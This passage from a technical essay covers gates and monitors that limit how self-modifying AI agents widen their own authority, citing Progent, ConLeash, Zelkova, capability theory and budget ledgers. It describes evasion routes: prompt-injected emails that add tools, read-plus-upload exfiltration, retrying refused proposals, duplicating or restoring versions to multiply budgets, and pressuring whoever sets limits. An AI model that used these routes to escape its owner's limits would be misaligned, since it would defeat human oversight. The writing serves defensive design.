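| C | Wider | No | 150 paid calls a day | Still 100 paid calls a day |
| D | Incomparable | No | Network access ends, no credential | Nothing changes |

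Both rules respect the ceiling, but clamping has odd results for C and D. For C, the agent asks for more than the ceiling allows and still gains 50 calls a day. It would gain the same 50 if it asked for a million, so it has no reason to ask only for what it needs. For D, clamping removes the network access that the agent offered in exchange for the credential, but withholds the credential. The result is identical to proposal A, which the agent didn't propose at that point and whose effects nobody has tested.

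Clamping works better for a plain number than for code. A harness edit usually comes as a program with the permissions it needs. If the gate installs the program but trims the permissions, the program may fail halfway through a job. Refusing the whole proposal leaves a working version in place and lets the agent know that it must submit something smaller. It seems best for the gate to refuse whole proposals and for the monitor to keep the clamp in case the gate accepts something by mistake.

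The strictest rule is a special case of refusing whole. The gate normally accepts nothing outside B, so if the owner sets B equal to P, it accepts a proposal only when P′ ⊆ P. Of the four proposals, only A would pass. The owner must also decide whether B shrinks with each accepted change. If it does, only a new grant can restore the network access that proposal A gave up. If B stays the same, a request to restore that access would widen authority but stay below the ceiling.

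### Rules that work in opposite directions

So far each row has been a list of things the agent may do, and a longer list means more authority. Real policies also contain prohibitions, and deleting one widens authority. The slides for *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (Amazon Web Services, 2020) include a sample policy with two rules. The first allows one account to read the files in a storage bucket. The second denies every action on those files unless the request comes from a particular private network. Together they let that account read the files only from that network.

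If someone deletes the second rule, the policy becomes shorter and the account can read the files from anywhere. If someone changes only the network's name in that rule, the change is incomparable, because the account gains access from the new network and loses it from the old one. The text of an edit therefore doesn't reliably show its effect, and a gate that searched proposals for added permissions would find none in either case.

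The same problem arises with numbers, as Soni's notification threshold showed. In his runtime, an action with score s goes ahead unhindered if s < θ, where θ is the threshold. Under a rule that sets a minimum safety score, it goes ahead unhindered if s ≥ θ. Lowering θ therefore narrows authority in his runtime but widens it under a minimum safety score.

The gate can determine whether changing a number widens authority if the policy format marks, for each numerical field, whether raising or lowering the value permits more, or if the gate compares the actions permitted before and after the change. The second method is safer because it also covers rules that interact, such as a prohibition that applies only above a certain score.

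### Turning the comparison into a question for a solver

Software can compare two sets of permitted requests without listing them. It translates each policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows. It then uses a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to check whether the new policy allows any request that the old one refused. The usual tools are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which can handle numbers and text as well as true and false values.

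Suppose that the coding agent's repository contains only a source folder and a test folder, and that the owner has written the policy for writing as two rules:

- Allow a write if the path begins with repo/
- Forbid a write if the path begins with repo/tests/

Proposal B then amounts to deleting the second rule. For a path x, the formulas are:

old(x) = begins(x, repo/) and not begins(x, repo/tests/)

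new(x) = begins(x, repo/)

The solver has to find an x for which new(x) is true and old(x) is false. For old(x) to be false, x must either begin with something other than repo/ or begin with repo/tests/. The first option contradicts new(x), so the solver can return any path that begins with repo/tests/, such as repo/tests/test_login.py. The change therefore widens authority, and the maintainer can see why from the example.

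The reverse question is whether the old policy allowed any request that the new one refuses. Here, such a request would need a path that both begins with repo/ and doesn't, so there is no solution. If both questions have solutions, the change is incomparable. If neither does, the two policies allow the same requests, even if their wording differs.

The gate can run the same check against the ceiling instead of the old policy. For proposal C, it searches for a number of daily calls n with n ≤ 200 and n > 150. The solver can return 151, which proves that C breaches the ceiling.

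Amazon's cloud business has a tool called Zelkova for this kind of comparison. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes how it translates access policies into formulas, compares what they allow and checks them for required properties. The problem it solves is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *CloudSec* (2023), which presents an open-source tool of the same kind, reports performance cliffs in two widely used solvers, so a small change to a policy could make a quick comparison very slow. A gate therefore needs a time limit on each comparison and should refuse any proposal that exceeds it, as it would any other change it can't classify.

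A solver can also analyse one policy correctly but miss the effect of others. In a cloud service, several policies often decide a request together. Some belong to the user, some to the resource, and others limit a whole group of accounts. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a later Amazon analyser that examines these types together. The coding agent's requests may also depend on several policies if its harness, its operating system and the package registry each have their own rules. An edit that allows a new request can look harmless while a prohibition elsewhere still blocks that request, but a later edit may remove the prohibition. The gate should compare the combined result of all the policies and repeat the comparison whenever any of them changes.

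Some tools measure how permissive a policy is instead of comparing two policies request by request. *CloudSec* mentions one called Quacky, which uses solvers to count the requests a policy allows. This count could help an owner find overly broad permissions, but it can't replace the comparison, because an incomparable change such as proposal D can lower the count and still add a dangerous request.

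People who review a refusal may also need more than one example of a newly permitted request. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes how Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer, a service built on Zelkova, condenses a complex policy into a short list of statements about who has access to a resource. A gate could produce such a list for the old and new policies and show a reviewer the difference.

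### Progent and policies that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a solver to the policies of AI agents. The system checks each tool call against rules that allow or forbid a tool for certain arguments. A call goes ahead only if at least one rule allows it and none forbids it. A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the task goes on. For each update, the solver checks whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. If so, the update takes effect automatically; otherwise, it needs approval.

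In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first it may only search for that email. One task is to send a summary of recent emails over Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading emails and using Slack. The solver finds that the new policy would allow calls the first one refused, so the update waits for approval. After the assistant looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that recipient. The solver finds that this would allow no new calls, so the limit takes effect at once.

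One of the recent emails then contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the instruction leads the model to add the tool for sending email, the solver detects the widening and the approver can refuse it. The solver would also flag the useful request for the email reader, because it determines whether authority would grow and has no information on whether it should. If the approver refused every increase and no other rule let the assistant read emails, the assistant couldn't write its summary.

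Shi and colleagues define expansion and narrowing in two ways that don't quite agree. In their overview, an update is an expansion if the new set of calls is strictly larger than the old one, and a narrowing otherwise. Read literally, this makes proposal D a narrowing, because its set isn't strictly larger, and the agent would receive the credential automatically. Their formal definition and algorithm treat an update as a narrowing only if the new set lies inside the old one. A gate should use this second test, which sends D for approval.

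Progent also lets an organisation set generic policies, which stay fixed across all tasks. A generic policy blocks only the calls it explicitly forbids. In the algorithm, a call that the generic policy doesn't mention passes to the policy for the task, which may allow it. The combined policy can therefore allow more than the generic one, although the paper claims it never does. To make the generic policy a ceiling on what a task's policy can allow, the software would have to require that both policies allow the call, as the clamp does.

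On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. This result provides little evidence about automatic refusal, because the researchers set the system to approve every expansion to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which cut successful attacks to 2.5% without any updates. Attacks succeeded slightly less often when the system refused all expansions than when it approved them all. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

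Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read. That figure comes from assistants doing short tasks with a fixed set of tools. The share could be much higher in a system that writes new tools for itself, and in the running example three of the four proposals that declare a change in permissions would add new ones. Progent's guarantee also depends on complete mediation, meaning that every tool call must pass through it. When it runs as a separate proxy between an agent and its tool servers, it can't control tools built into the agent.

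### ConLeash and the choice of order

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which compares each tool call with what the user has already approved. It converts the call into a record of four fields: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. The call goes ahead if all four fields fit within one approved record and no conflicting prohibition applies. If nothing covers the call, ConLeash asks the user and offers narrower and broader approvals, such as for one file or its whole folder.

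Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read and write ordinary local files, with results going to the agent's context. The agent then tries to read the file where a Linux computer stores its encrypted passwords. The source is local, the destination is the agent's context and reading is an approved action, so three of the fields match the approval. But the approval covers only non-sensitive data, and the password file is sensitive, so ConLeash prompts the user.

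Li and colleagues replayed 50 work sessions from six software developers, with 1,435 tool calls, and judged that 291 of the calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them (95.5%). The common "Always Allow" setting, which approves a tool for all later calls, caught none. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model decides whether a call is risky, caught six. Li and colleagues point out that Auto mode checks for inherently dangerous commands and has no record of what the user approved earlier, so the comparison reflects a difference in purpose more than in quality. They labelled the calls themselves, using the same definition of a boundary that ConLeash uses.

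A gate could adapt this method to compare two policies by checking whether each allowance in the new policy fits inside one in the old policy. The check is simple and fast, but sometimes too strict. Suppose the old policy allowed reading in folders X and Y separately, and the new one allows reading in a parent folder that can contain only those two. Neither old allowance covers the new one by itself, so the gate would refuse the change even though it doesn't widen authority, which is called a false refusal. The check also needs a separate rule for prohibitions, because deleting one can widen authority without adding an allowance. A solver avoids both problems by comparing the complete policies, but its running time is less predictable.

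Any such comparison depends on the order the designer chooses for each field. ConLeash ranks the internal network below the public internet, so an approval for internet addresses also covers internal ones unless a more specific pattern excludes them. This is questionable, because internal servers often hold private data and accept requests they would refuse from outside. For most agents, it would be safer to treat the two as incomparable, so that permission to reach one never implies permission to reach the other.

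The comparison takes ConLeash 8.2 milliseconds. A language model first has to translate the tool call into the four fields, which takes 4.69 seconds and causes many of the errors. In one type of error, the model classified a later call by the same tool more strictly than the call the user had approved, so ConLeash asked the user an unnecessary question. Classifying a call too leniently could wrongly let it through. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that decisions are correct relative to the translated record. A gate can avoid much of this uncertainty if people write grants in fixed fields and agents must declare permissions in the same fields, so that no model has to interpret either one.

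## Widening that a comparison of rules does not show

Proposal E replaces the coding agent's test runner with one that declares the same permissions but also sends reports to a remote server that the owner never approved. E passes the authority test because the declared permissions are unchanged (P′ = P). The ceiling doesn't block E either, since those permissions already lie within it.

The gate has compared what the runner declares, but nothing so far prevents the runner from doing more than it declares. If the runner operates inside the agent's sandbox and every network request passes through the monitor, the monitor blocks the reports because the grant covers only the package registry. If the runner is a separate service with its own connection, the monitor receives only a request to run the tests and allows it.

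In the case Zhang and Zhang construct, the old runner runs tests locally, while the new one can't finish without reporting to its server. After the switch, the agent can't test anything without network access. The task now needs more authority, so an owner who wants the tests to run has a reason to grant it. Zhang and Zhang warn that if a system gave an agent whatever authority its task needed, an attacker who could alter the agent would decide how much authority it got. The gate should therefore judge E before it takes effect, when refusing it means losing only the new runner's features.

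If the gate can install the runner in a sandbox that enforces its declared permissions, it can let E through to the other tests. The reports will fail, and perhaps the test runs too, but no data will leave. If the gate has no such sandbox, it should refuse E.

### Permission and authority in object-capability systems

Object-capability researchers have studied the difference between what rules allow and what a program can cause. In an object-capability system, a program can act on something only if it holds a reference to it, and holding the reference is all the permission it needs. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers only direct access, from authority, which includes what a program can cause through others.

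A program can gain authority without any change in permissions. For example, a program called Alice has permission to read a computer's password file and to talk to a second program, Bob, which has no permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file. Bob's authority depends on how Alice behaves as well as on the arrangement of permissions. An edit to Alice's code can therefore give Bob authority, and a comparison of permissions before and after the edit will show no difference.

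Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound authority without knowing it exactly. An arrangement-only bound uses just the permissions and assumes that every program passes on whatever it can. For Bob and the password file, this bound can only yield "no" or "maybe". A partially behavioural bound also uses what some of the programs are known to do, so it is tighter. For example, if Alice's code only ever tells Bob the file's length, the "maybe" becomes a "no".

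The second kind of bound is fragile in a self-modifying system, because an edit to the code can undo the behaviour the bound relies on. A gate can safely rely on the behaviour of programs that the system can't change, such as the monitor or a fixed filter in front of a database. It should assume worst-case behaviour from everything the system can rewrite.

Miller and Shapiro also compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. cp receives the names of two files and opens them itself, so it must run with the power to open any file the user could name. cat can do the same job with two files that the shell has already opened for it. On ordinary systems, cat still runs with all of the user's authority, but for this job it needs access only to those two files. A gate could require new tools to use resources that have already been opened for them, as cat does here. If a test runner received only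 the open repository and a place to write results, it could do so few things that the gate wouldn't have to analyze its code.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), defines permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions for a small programming language and distinguishes current from eventual authority. A gate has to check both, because a change can leave current authority as it was but increase the authority the system may acquire later.

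### Six classes of change

Zhang and Zhang identify six overlapping classes of change that can make a grant out of date. A change in any of these classes can leave the declared permissions as they were.

| Class | Example | What can grow under the same permissions | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | New model, instructions or memory | The uses the agent makes of its permissions | Continue only if the grant covers this kind of change |
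| Capability | Changed code behind a tool | The effects of an action already allowed | Work out the agent's authority again |
| Delegation | New sub-agent | The number of programs using the authority | Give the sub-agent less, for its subtask only |
| Task or phase | From testing to deployment | The consequences of the next action | Separate permissions for each phase |
| Trust context | An email stored as an instruction | The influence of outsiders | Track where text came from |
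| Enforcement | Changed approval, logging or rollback | What the agent can do unchecked | Refuse, and allow changes only from outside |

Sub-agents raise questions of their own about shared limits, which belong with the treatment of copies in the next section.

#### Permissions that are harmless apart

An agent can disclose a secret from private files to outsiders only if it can both read the files and send messages. If Out(X) is the set of outcomes that an agent can bring about with a set of permissions X, then disclosure of the secret is in neither Out({read}) nor Out({send}), but it is in Out({read, send}).

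The set comparison in the previous section misses this because it treats authority as a list of separate effects. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge the same limit in their non-amplification theorem, which bounds individual effects but not the flow of information between them. An owner who approves reading in one row of a grant and sending in another has also approved the combination, perhaps without noticing. The coding agent may already have this problem, since it can read the whole repository and reach one package registry. If that registry accepts uploads, the agent can publish private code without any change to its permissions.

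The grant needs a rule about data flow, such as one that forbids sending anything from the repository over the network. ConLeash, which compares each tool call with the user's earlier approvals, can express part of such a rule because a single approval covers both the source and the destination of data. The coding agent's four separate rows can't express any of it.

Changes that are harmless on their own can also widen authority when combined. Zhang and Zhang describe two permitted edits, one adding a software library and a later one changing a configuration file, that together open a network path neither would open alone. They call this compositional drift and consider it the main open problem in their model. A gate that compares each version only with the one before it will let small steps add up, so it should also estimate the authority of the complete new version and compare that with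 the grant. Surapani and colleagues found the same weakness in checks on actions, and they list the lack of limits on combined effects among the main gaps in authorisation for agents.

#### A tool whose code changes

A tool can change without any proposal from the agent. For example, an agent may call a translation tool through a short local program that forwards the text to a remote service. The company that runs it can change what the service does while the local program stays the same. Some systems cancel a grant whenever a tool's declared description changes, but Zhang and Zhang point out that an identical description doesn't show that the effects are the same. These systems also interrupt agents over harmless updates that change the description but not the effects.

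For a tool that runs locally, the gate can record a hash of the code and refuse to run any other version. It can't do this for a remote service, so the cautious assumption is that the service's operator may do anything with the data the agent sends. There are too many tools to read each one by hand. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

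#### Outside text that becomes an instruction

Agents read web pages, emails and bug reports, and many save lessons from what they read. Suppose a stranger's bug report recommends running a certain script before every test, and the coding agent saves this as a general rule. The agent's permissions haven't changed, but the stranger now has some say in how it uses them, just as Bob gained the use of Alice's permission through her behaviour. The stranger has gained authority without appearing in the grant.

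Zhang and Zhang count text as part of what controls an agent if it can influence a later protected action. A web page that helps with one answer may not qualify, but the same page does once it is saved in memory or turned into a skill. They cite studies in which attackers turned lessons that were correct in one situation into harmful general rules. The gate can't judge the content of every note, but it can record where each one came from. Surapani and colleagues recommend using that record when the agent acts, so that the monitor checks both whether the user delegated the action and whether the text that prompted it was allowed to do so. An instruction from a stranger's bug report would then fail the second check even if the user had delegated the action.

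#### A new phase of the task

When an agent moves from testing its work to pushing it to a shared server, nobody submits a proposal, so the gate has nothing to check. Whether the push widens the agent's authority depends on how the owner wrote the grant. The monitor blocks the push if the grant forbids it. If the grant allows "commands in the repository", the agent already had the authority to push and is only now using it.

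Zhang and Zhang's record of authority has a field for the phase, so an owner can allow one set of effects during testing and another during deployment. The monitor must learn the phase from a source that the agent doesn't control. Otherwise, the agent could gain deployment permissions by announcing that deployment had begun. Separate phases also suit an assistant that drafts messages before sending them, since the owner can let it draft freely but require approval before it sends anything.

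#### Changes to logging and approval

Suppose an agent may make payments with a person's approval, and a proposal removes the approval step. The list of effects stays the same, but the agent can now make payments alone. Removing a log has a subtler result, because the agent can take only the same actions as before but can now take some of them without anyone finding out. Without a means of rollback, mistakes that the owner could have reversed become permanent.

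Zhang and Zhang treat all of these as changes to enforcement and recommend refusing them, with a separate route for people with a legitimate reason to make them. For changes of this kind, Ganesan's byte-by-byte comparison of files is a better test than any comparison of permissions.

### Whether greater competence counts

Suppose a better model replaces the one in the coding agent and the permissions stay the same. The new model finds flaws in code that the old one missed and can plan longer chains of actions.

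When a system switches to a more capable model, its authority arguably grows even if its rules stay the same, because authority includes everything the system can bring about. Permission to run code in a sandbox, for example, gives an agent much more authority if it can find a weakness in the sandbox. OpenAI models got past their isolation in July, but weaker models under the same controls might not have.

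A gate that counted skill as authority would have to refuse almost every useful change, including the short note on SymPy's test runner that made Claude Code more competent. Skill is also hard to measure by rule. More importantly, a bound based only on the arrangement already allows for the worst possible use of the agent's permissions. A more skilful agent may come closer to that bound, but it can't exceed it as long as the monitor covers every route.

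For a gate, the second position seems better, but that depends on how the owner chose the limit. Owners may grant broad permissions because they believe the present agent couldn't do much harm with them. That belief is not part of the grant, and a better model can make it false. Zhang and Zhang attach to each grant a list of the changes it survives, which can be written so that a switch of model suspends the grant. The owner should also re-examine the ceiling and the sandbox after a large gain in skill, although the gate need not class that gain as widening.

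One proposed rule for self-modifying learners caps something that sounds like competence. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a learner that changes itself can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples. A learner picks a predictor from a family of candidates, and a richer family is more likely to contain one that fits the examples by luck. A common measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

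Their example is a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With polynomials of degree up to d, the VC dimension is d + 1, so cubics can produce all 16 labellings of any four distinct points but not all 32 labellings of five. The learner raises d by one whenever this looks useful on its data. Without a cap, the family of polynomials can grow until a good fit to the data is no evidence of accuracy on new cases, even if every step looks like progress. Wang and colleagues prove that learning stays reliable for every possible source of data exactly when all the families the learner could reach, taken together, have bounded capacity. Their "Two-Gate" rule accepts a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a margin τ and keeps capacity below a cap K(m), where m is the number of training examples.

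This cap has no bearing on permissions. A learner that can only fit straight lines could still hold every password in a company. Without permissions, even a learner with unlimited capacity could affect nothing. The rule is useful in the gate's tests of behaviour, where it reduces the risk that a better score is due to luck. Even there, the guarantee assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of a coding agent's tasks.

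### Limits on calculating authority

In general, a gate cannot calculate authority exactly. One reason lies in the rules for passing on permissions, and the other in the programs that use those permissions.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied the rules by which rights in a system change. They represented the system as a table with a row for every subject (a user or a program) and a column for every object (a file or another subject). Each cell holds the subject's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table through a fixed series of steps, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular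 right into a cell that lacked it. They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, a set of lecture slides by Rothstein (2005), outlines how the proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and a right that the subject holds over itself stands for the symbol on the square. Another right marks the machine's position and state. Each subject owns the next one, so a command can find the neighbouring square. Every move of the machine becomes a command, and creating a subject adds a square to the tape. One right enters the table only if the machine stops. An algorithm that could determine whether this right ever appears could also determine whether any given Turing machine stops, and Alan Turing showed in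 the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

Despite this undecidability result, researchers have proved the safety question decidable for at least three protection systems. Miller and Shapiro complain that many people take the undecidability result to mean that nobody can ever settle the question. Harrison and colleagues compared their result with a known one about grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings, but designers can still prove that the grammar of a particular programming language has no such sentence.

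Harrison and colleagues also showed that the question is decidable when every command consists of a single step. They admitted that such systems aren't very realistic, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two steps. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a mistake in the proof of how hard this restricted question is. The proof, which several textbooks had repeated, wrongly assumed that deletions make no difference. Both the restricted result and the general impossibility still stand. The general question remains undecidable even when deletion is forbidden, according to Purdue University's lecture notes, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

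A more useful restriction appeared in the same year. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a system in which the question is decidable in time proportional to the system's size. Their take-grant model represents subjects and objects as points and rights as arrows between them. A program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and a program with the "grant" right can pass its own rights on. Because rights spread only in these ways, we can find out whether a program can acquire one largely by following the arrows.

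A designer can therefore avoid the difficulty by keeping the rules simple. The coding agent's grant has four fixed rows and no command that creates new holders of rights, so a gate can easily compute every permission the agent could reach. If agents could create sub-agents and invent new ways to pass rights between them, the gate might not be able to compute this.

The designer should also decide what counts as a new right. Tripunitara and Li show that Harrison and colleagues' definition compares a cell's contents after each step with its contents just before that step, while the more natural definition compares them with the contents at the start. The two definitions differ when a system gives up a right and later regains it. If the coding agent drops network access under proposal A and then asks for it back, granting the request is a leak under the first definition but not under the second.

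Even when the permissions are fixed, a gate can't determine everything a program could do with them. Harrison and colleagues deliberately left this out, since their model contains no general computation apart from the commands. Zhang and Zhang define the effective authority A(S, L) as every effect an agent in state S can produce by a finite sequence of actions, each permitted by the record L. The permitted actions usually include running commands, and a command can start any program. To determine whether some program eventually produces a certain effect, the gate would again have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. The gate also can't inspect the code of remote services.

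### Whether the self-improvement theorem applies to authority

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about gates in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They model an agent and its proposed replacement as programs, and the gate as a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or refuses the replacement. A gate is sound if it accepts only genuine improvements and complete if it never refuses one. No gate can be both sound and complete for every pair of programs.

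To keep the proof simple, they give a program a score of 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0. Now let q be a program that first works out the gate's own verdict on q:

- If V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0.
- If V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, q is not an improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate refuses q, q would have been an improvement, so the gate is incomplete.

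The gate still fails if it uses random numbers and accepts a small chance of error, or if it remembers earlier decisions. Keeping its code secret makes the program it fails on harder to construct, but that program still exists. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a gate judging single proposals, the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. Their further theorem shows that even a procedure that only has to find one improvement among many proposals is impossible.

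The theorem is about improvement, and Moser and colleagues don't apply it to permissions. But their proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and can take two comparable values. A program's actual effects depend only on its behaviour, so the same construction applies. Let q do something forbidden if the gate accepts it and nothing new if the gate refuses it. Accepting q would widen the system's effects, and refusing it would be a false refusal. Therefore, no automatic gate can accept exactly the code changes that would never produce a forbidden effect.

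Unlike a failure to improve, however, a forbidden effect happens at a particular moment, so a monitor can stop it then without having predicted it. If the monitor covers every protected effect, the gate can check what the enforced permissions would let any program do. The result doesn't depend on how q behaves, so the proof doesn't apply. The gate can accept q, and the monitor will block the forbidden effect when q attempts it.

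The theorem thus limits a gate that tries to predict what code will do, but not one that compares permissions in a simple enough format and leaves their enforcement to a monitor. The second kind of gate still faces the prediction problem where enforcement is incomplete, as with the test runner that has its own connection, and where effects that are each allowed combine to cause harm.

Both guarantees become possible when the gate evaluates only a limited number of proposals and runs each for a limited time. A program that has to compute the gate's verdict can't finish within the time limit, because the gate itself takes longer than that. But the guarantees then cover only what happens within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each new version solves one slow task faster but can no longer solve another. With ten tasks, the score under a time limit rises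 from 0 to 5 over five updates, while the number of tasks the program can solve without a time limit falls from 10 to 5. Test runs for authority have the same weakness, since they can't reveal an effect that occurs only after the run has ended. A monitor avoids this because it checks actions for as long as the program is in use.

### Remedies and what they cost

Since exact authority is out of reach, Zhang and Zhang recommend an over-approximation A#, an estimate that may include too much but never leaves anything out. If A# lies within the permitted effects, the true authority A must too:

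A(S, L) ⊆ A#(S, L) ⊆ permitted effects

Overestimating what a change allows causes false refusals. If the gate can't determine what a new test script will do, it has to assume that the script will do everything a program on that machine can do. If the machine has an unrestricted network connection, A# includes sending data anywhere, and the gate must refuse even a script that only counts failed tests. If the script runs in a sandbox with no network, A# no longer includes sending data, and the gate can accept the script. Tighter confinement therefore reduces false refusals without better analysis of code, and is probably the most useful thing for an engineer to work on.

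The crudest over-approximation is to treat every change as a widening. Zhang and Zhang mention systems that cancel a grant if a single byte of the agent's state changes. Such a system catches every change to the agent's own state, but it also stops the agent for saving a harmless note. A later section gives figures from tests of particular gates on how often they interrupt useful work.

If a restricted language lets proposals only set numbers and choose from a list of known tools, the gate can compute exactly how each proposal would affect permissions. Like Soni's format for policy changes, however, such a language cannot express most useful improvements. A less severe restriction lets the system propose any code, provided that it attaches a proof that the code stays within its permissions. The gate then only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

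Moser and colleagues discuss a gate that requires proof of improvement, and cite the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such a gate approves only genuine improvements, but it must miss infinitely many of them. A gate that requires proof of harmlessness must likewise miss infinitely many harmless changes. Running a program for long enough will reveal a forbidden effect if there is one, but no run, however long, can show that none will ever occur, and no fixed proof system can prove this for every program of which it is true. In practice, the larger problem may be that few people or agents can write such proofs for ordinary software.

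As a last resort, the gate can refuse any change it can't classify. Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization*, a set of course notes, explains why this default is safer. A list of permitted things blocks anything its author forgot, which a list of forbidden things would let through. Refusing when in doubt hinders inventive changes most, because unusual changes are the hardest to classify. A system that learns from its refusals may end up proposing small, conventional edits instead.

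### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, has raised an objection that applies to any gate that works by refusal. Refusing a plan leaves in place the goal that produced it, so a strong optimiser will look for the best plan still available, which may be close to the refused one and have nearly the same harmful result. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. Each new prohibition leads the optimiser to another plan that the prohibition's author didn't think of.

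Repeated attempts can get a harmful proposal past a gate that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that a gate wrongly accepts one harmful proposal in a thousand and that its mistakes are independent. If the system submits a thousand different harmful proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A system that learned from each refusal could do better, even without intending to deceive, because it only has to keep whatever works, as all the improvement loops in the first section do. A gate can slow this search by limiting how many versions of a refused proposal the system may submit, but it can't rely on that limit alone.

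The best reply is that the objection applies mainly to lists of forbidden things. Under a ceiling, the system may cause only the effects that a person has listed, and everything else is blocked, even effects nobody thought of. The non-amplification theorem covers every sequence of actions, including those a very capable optimiser would find, so the nearest unblocked strategy consists of effects the owner has agreed to. A sound over-approximation can err only by refusing, so there are no wrong acceptances for the system to exploit.

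An optimiser will search for routes that the monitor doesn't cover, and engineers can't prove that they have found them all. It may combine permitted effects in ways that the owner never considered, such as reading private code and uploading it to a registry. It may also try to influence the people who can raise the ceiling on its authority. Better confinement and rules about data flow reduce the first two dangers, but neither removes them. Whoever sets the ceiling should therefore assume that the system will one day use every effect it permits, in the most harmful combination, and should exclude any effect that would be unacceptable if used that way.

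## Keeping copies, sub-agents and restored versions within one limit

The comparisons so far are between one version of a system and the version before it, but a self-modifying system can have several versions running at once. It may try two improvements in parallel, bring back an older version or hand part of a job to a helper. Each version or helper can stay within the permissions that the gate approved while their total authority grows.

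Suppose the coding agent proposes to run as two copies, each with its own method of repairing bugs. Neither copy has a permission that the agent lacked, so P′ = P for both and both pass the authority test. But each copy may make 100 paid calls a day, so together they can make 200, the number the gate refused in proposal C.

Zhang and Zhang list the authority of whole populations and revocation across generations among the problems their model leaves unsolved. Zhu and Wang (2026) address both in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. In their example, a version is allowed to spend 100 units on payments and run one program at a time. It produces two successors with harmless changes. If each successor inherits the grant, the pair can spend 200 units and run two programs at a time.

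Duplicated budgets are one of six such failures in the paper. In the others, copies combine partial permissions, descendants stay active after an ancestor is revoked, an old version stays active beside its replacement, a restored version regains authority it had already used up, or a candidate certifies itself. Checking each new version in isolation can miss all of these except perhaps the last.

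### Dividing 100 units

Zhu and Wang let versions divide a grant but never copy it. A ledger kept outside every agent lists each version, its parent, its permissions and how much of its grant it has used. The monitor checks the ledger before each protected effect. When a version splits, it is marked as retired in the ledger, and its successors receive shares of whatever it had left.

For a grant of G units, let c be everything that any version has spent under the grant, and let bᵢ be what active version i has left. The ledger accepts a change only if

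c + Σ bᵢ ≤ G.

Suppose that version V1 holds the 100 units and splits into V2, with 60, and V3, with 40.

| Event | Spent so far | Left to active versions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 receives the grant | 0 | V1: 100 | 100 |
| V1 splits | 0 | V2: 60, V3: 40 | 100 |
| V2 spends 25 and V3 spends 10 | 35 | V2: 35, V3: 30 | 100 |
| V4 replaces V2 | 35 | V4: 35, V3: 30 | 100 |
| V3 splits | 35 | V4: 35, V5: 20, V6: 10 | 100 |
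| V4 spends 5 | 40 | V4: 30, V5: 20, V6: 10 | 100 |
| V7, with V2's old code, replaces V4 | 40 | V7: 30, V5: 20, V6: 10 | 100 |

V4 can't start with the 60 units that V2 had, because the ledger still includes the 25 that V2 spent. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, a version spent 90 of 100 tokens before it was replaced, and its successor could use only the remaining 10.

The final row shows a rollback. V7 runs the same files as V2 but gets only V4's leftover 30 units. The ledger identifies a version by a hash of its contents together with its ancestry and a new serial number, so V2's old approvals don't apply to V7. If it used only the hash of the files, a system could refill its budget by restoring a saved copy of itself.

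Strict division wastes some of the budget. If V6 finishes with 10 units unspent, V5 cannot receive them, and any units that a split leaves unassigned cannot be used under that grant. A person can issue a new grant only once no version under the old one is active. A separate population ceiling, which limits what all active versions may hold at one time, still applies under the new grant.

### Why replacement has to be one step

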